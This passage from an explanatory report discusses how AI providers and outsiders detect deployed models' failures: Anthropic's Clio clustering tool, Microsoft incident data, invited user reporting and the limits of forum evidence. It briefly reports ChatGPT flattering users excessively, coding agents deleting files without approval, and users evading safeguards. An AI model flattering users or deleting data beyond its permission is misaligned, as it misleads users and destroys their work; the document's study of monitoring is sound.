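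Anthropic has a broader tool, which it renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the original version. Claude answers a set question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted help with. The system groups similar answers with k-means, and Claude writes a title and summary for each group. Researchers see the groups but not the conversations. To protect privacy, the system drops any group with too few users or conversations.

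In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, the system put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a sample of a million real conversations, the system classified more than 10% as being about web and mobile app development. Such shares can help estimate exposure, but they don't show the total number of conversations.

The tool has also exposed failures that are hard to see from a forum. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a network of automated accounts that used Claude to produce spam for search engines. Their conversations broke the company's rules only when taken together. The tool also showed that Anthropic's filters sometimes missed harmful content when a user asked for a translation, and that they wrongly flagged job seekers who wanted advice on their own CVs.

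In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies, each using about 250,000 conversations from April and May. One group, the AI evaluator METR, studied sessions with Claude Code. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) states that the samples excluded business subscriptions and API customers. This data is therefore also missing many of the companies whose confidentiality rules keep employees from posting on forums.

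A sample of 250,000 sessions is also too small to reliably catch rare failures. If one session in a million goes badly wrong, the sample has only a 22% chance of including even one case, and the minimum group size would then exclude it from the results. Anthropic also redacted descriptions of how users got around its safeguards, so outside researchers cannot use the results to study those failures in detail.

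The groups are a poor guide to how common problems are. Anthropic warns that if a question asks Claude to criticise every conversation, Claude will find something to criticise in each. Anthropic also instructs Claude to prefer group titles that clearly describe harm, so a correct answer without caveats may end up under "overconfidence". The 94% accuracy figure comes from a test of conversation topics, so it does not apply to judgments about Claude's behaviour. Anthropic recommends using a classifier with fixed categories to estimate how common a problem is, and the open-ended groups for detail.

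### Failures that people report before monitors do

Providers also depend on people to tell them about failures. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, the figure Sidhu and colleagues cite, compared with 13.7% of incidents in the company's other cloud services. Among the generative AI incidents, 11.0% of those detected by automated monitors were false alarms, compared with 6.6% of those reported by people.

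The 38.3% covers incidents of all kinds, found by Microsoft's engineers as well as its customers, so it is not the share of safety failures that users discover. Most of the serious incidents that the researchers examined in detail were slow services or failed installations. Bad output, which users often reported, accounted for only 14.5%, including 3.8% in which a content filter malfunctioned. Almost half of the services were still in development or preview, and the monitors may have improved since. The study covers only detected incidents, so it cannot show how many both people and monitors missed.

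A provider's logs and a forum each contain evidence that the other lacks. The logs can show how much people used each version, what they tried to misuse it for, and which wrong answers they accepted without complaint. But if someone copies a faulty script from a chat and it deletes a database the next day, the logs won't record the loss, while the user may report it on a forum. Forum users can also describe faults in the software built around a model and problems that occur in several companies' products. Outsiders can read these posts without the provider's permission.

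### Asking users to report

A monitor can also invite people to report problems instead of waiting for them to post. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which anyone affected by a named AI product can submit a report. The organisation running the system pools the reports over time and acts when they show a pattern. That organisation could be the provider, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. The researchers knew of no public system of this kind in widespread use for AI.

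Their main model is VAERS, the US system for reporting health problems after vaccination. Officials look for problems that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. Detailed forms help show who is at risk. Doctors first noticed individual cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and later analysis of VAERS reports showed the risk was concentrated in younger men. A form for coding agents could similarly ask for the version, operating system and permission settings, which forum users often omit.

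Invited reports depend less than forum posts on whether a story is entertaining. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week of complaints online. Dai and colleagues point out that this failure affected many people and made for funny posts. A fault that affects few users, or is dull to describe, may never attract the same attention.

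An invitation to report problems can also reach people who would not visit a developer forum. For a study in 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation used a browser extension to collect reports from people who regretted watching videos YouTube recommended. It found that non-English speakers were the worst affected, a pattern that a monitor of English-language forums would probably have missed.

The main remaining bias is in who responds. Dai and colleagues warn that people may not know about the system, may find it too much trouble, or may try to manipulate it. Inviting a random sample of users makes the first two problems measurable. Suppose a provider asks the users of 10,000 random sessions whether the agent deleted anything it shouldn't have. About 2,000 answer, and 20 of them report a deletion, which suggests a rate of 1%. If 40% of the users who lost files answered but only 20% of the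 others did, there were 50 deletions in the 10,000 sessions, or 0.5%. A short follow-up with some of the people who did not answer can help estimate this difference in response rates, but a survey will still miss deletions that users have not noticed.

### Permissible conclusions

A single good log can prove that a failure is possible, but forum posts alone cannot establish how often it happens. They can sometimes support a comparison between models. Suppose Agent A has 20 times as many posts per session as Agent B. For B to be the agent that fails more often, A's users would have to be more than 20 times as likely to post about a failure, which is implausible if the two agents have similar customers. If A has only twice as many posts per session, a modest difference in posting habits could explain the gap. The reporting odds ratio cannot show which agent fails more often, because it compares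 only the mix of complaints about each one.

| Conclusion | Example | Data required | What forum posts alone can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | This agent can delete files without approval | One complete log from a known version, after checks for ordinary causes; ideally a reproduced failure | The full conclusion, if the log is good enough |
| Novelty | The failure began with the latest version | Earlier posts searched with the same filter, and repeated tests of the old and new versions | "We found no earlier reports" |
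| Direction of change | Deletions per session are increasing | Exposure in both periods, a correction for delay, and evidence that posting habits stayed the same | "Reports are increasing" |
| Ranking | Agent A deletes files more often than Agent B | The same measure of exposure for both, and similar posting probabilities or a gap too large for posting habits to explain; otherwise, tests of both on the same tasks | "Agent A attracts more reports" |
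| Frequency | One session in 10,000 ends in a deletion | A random sample of all relevant sessions, including those without complaints, with checks for missed failures and false alarms | No estimate of the rate |
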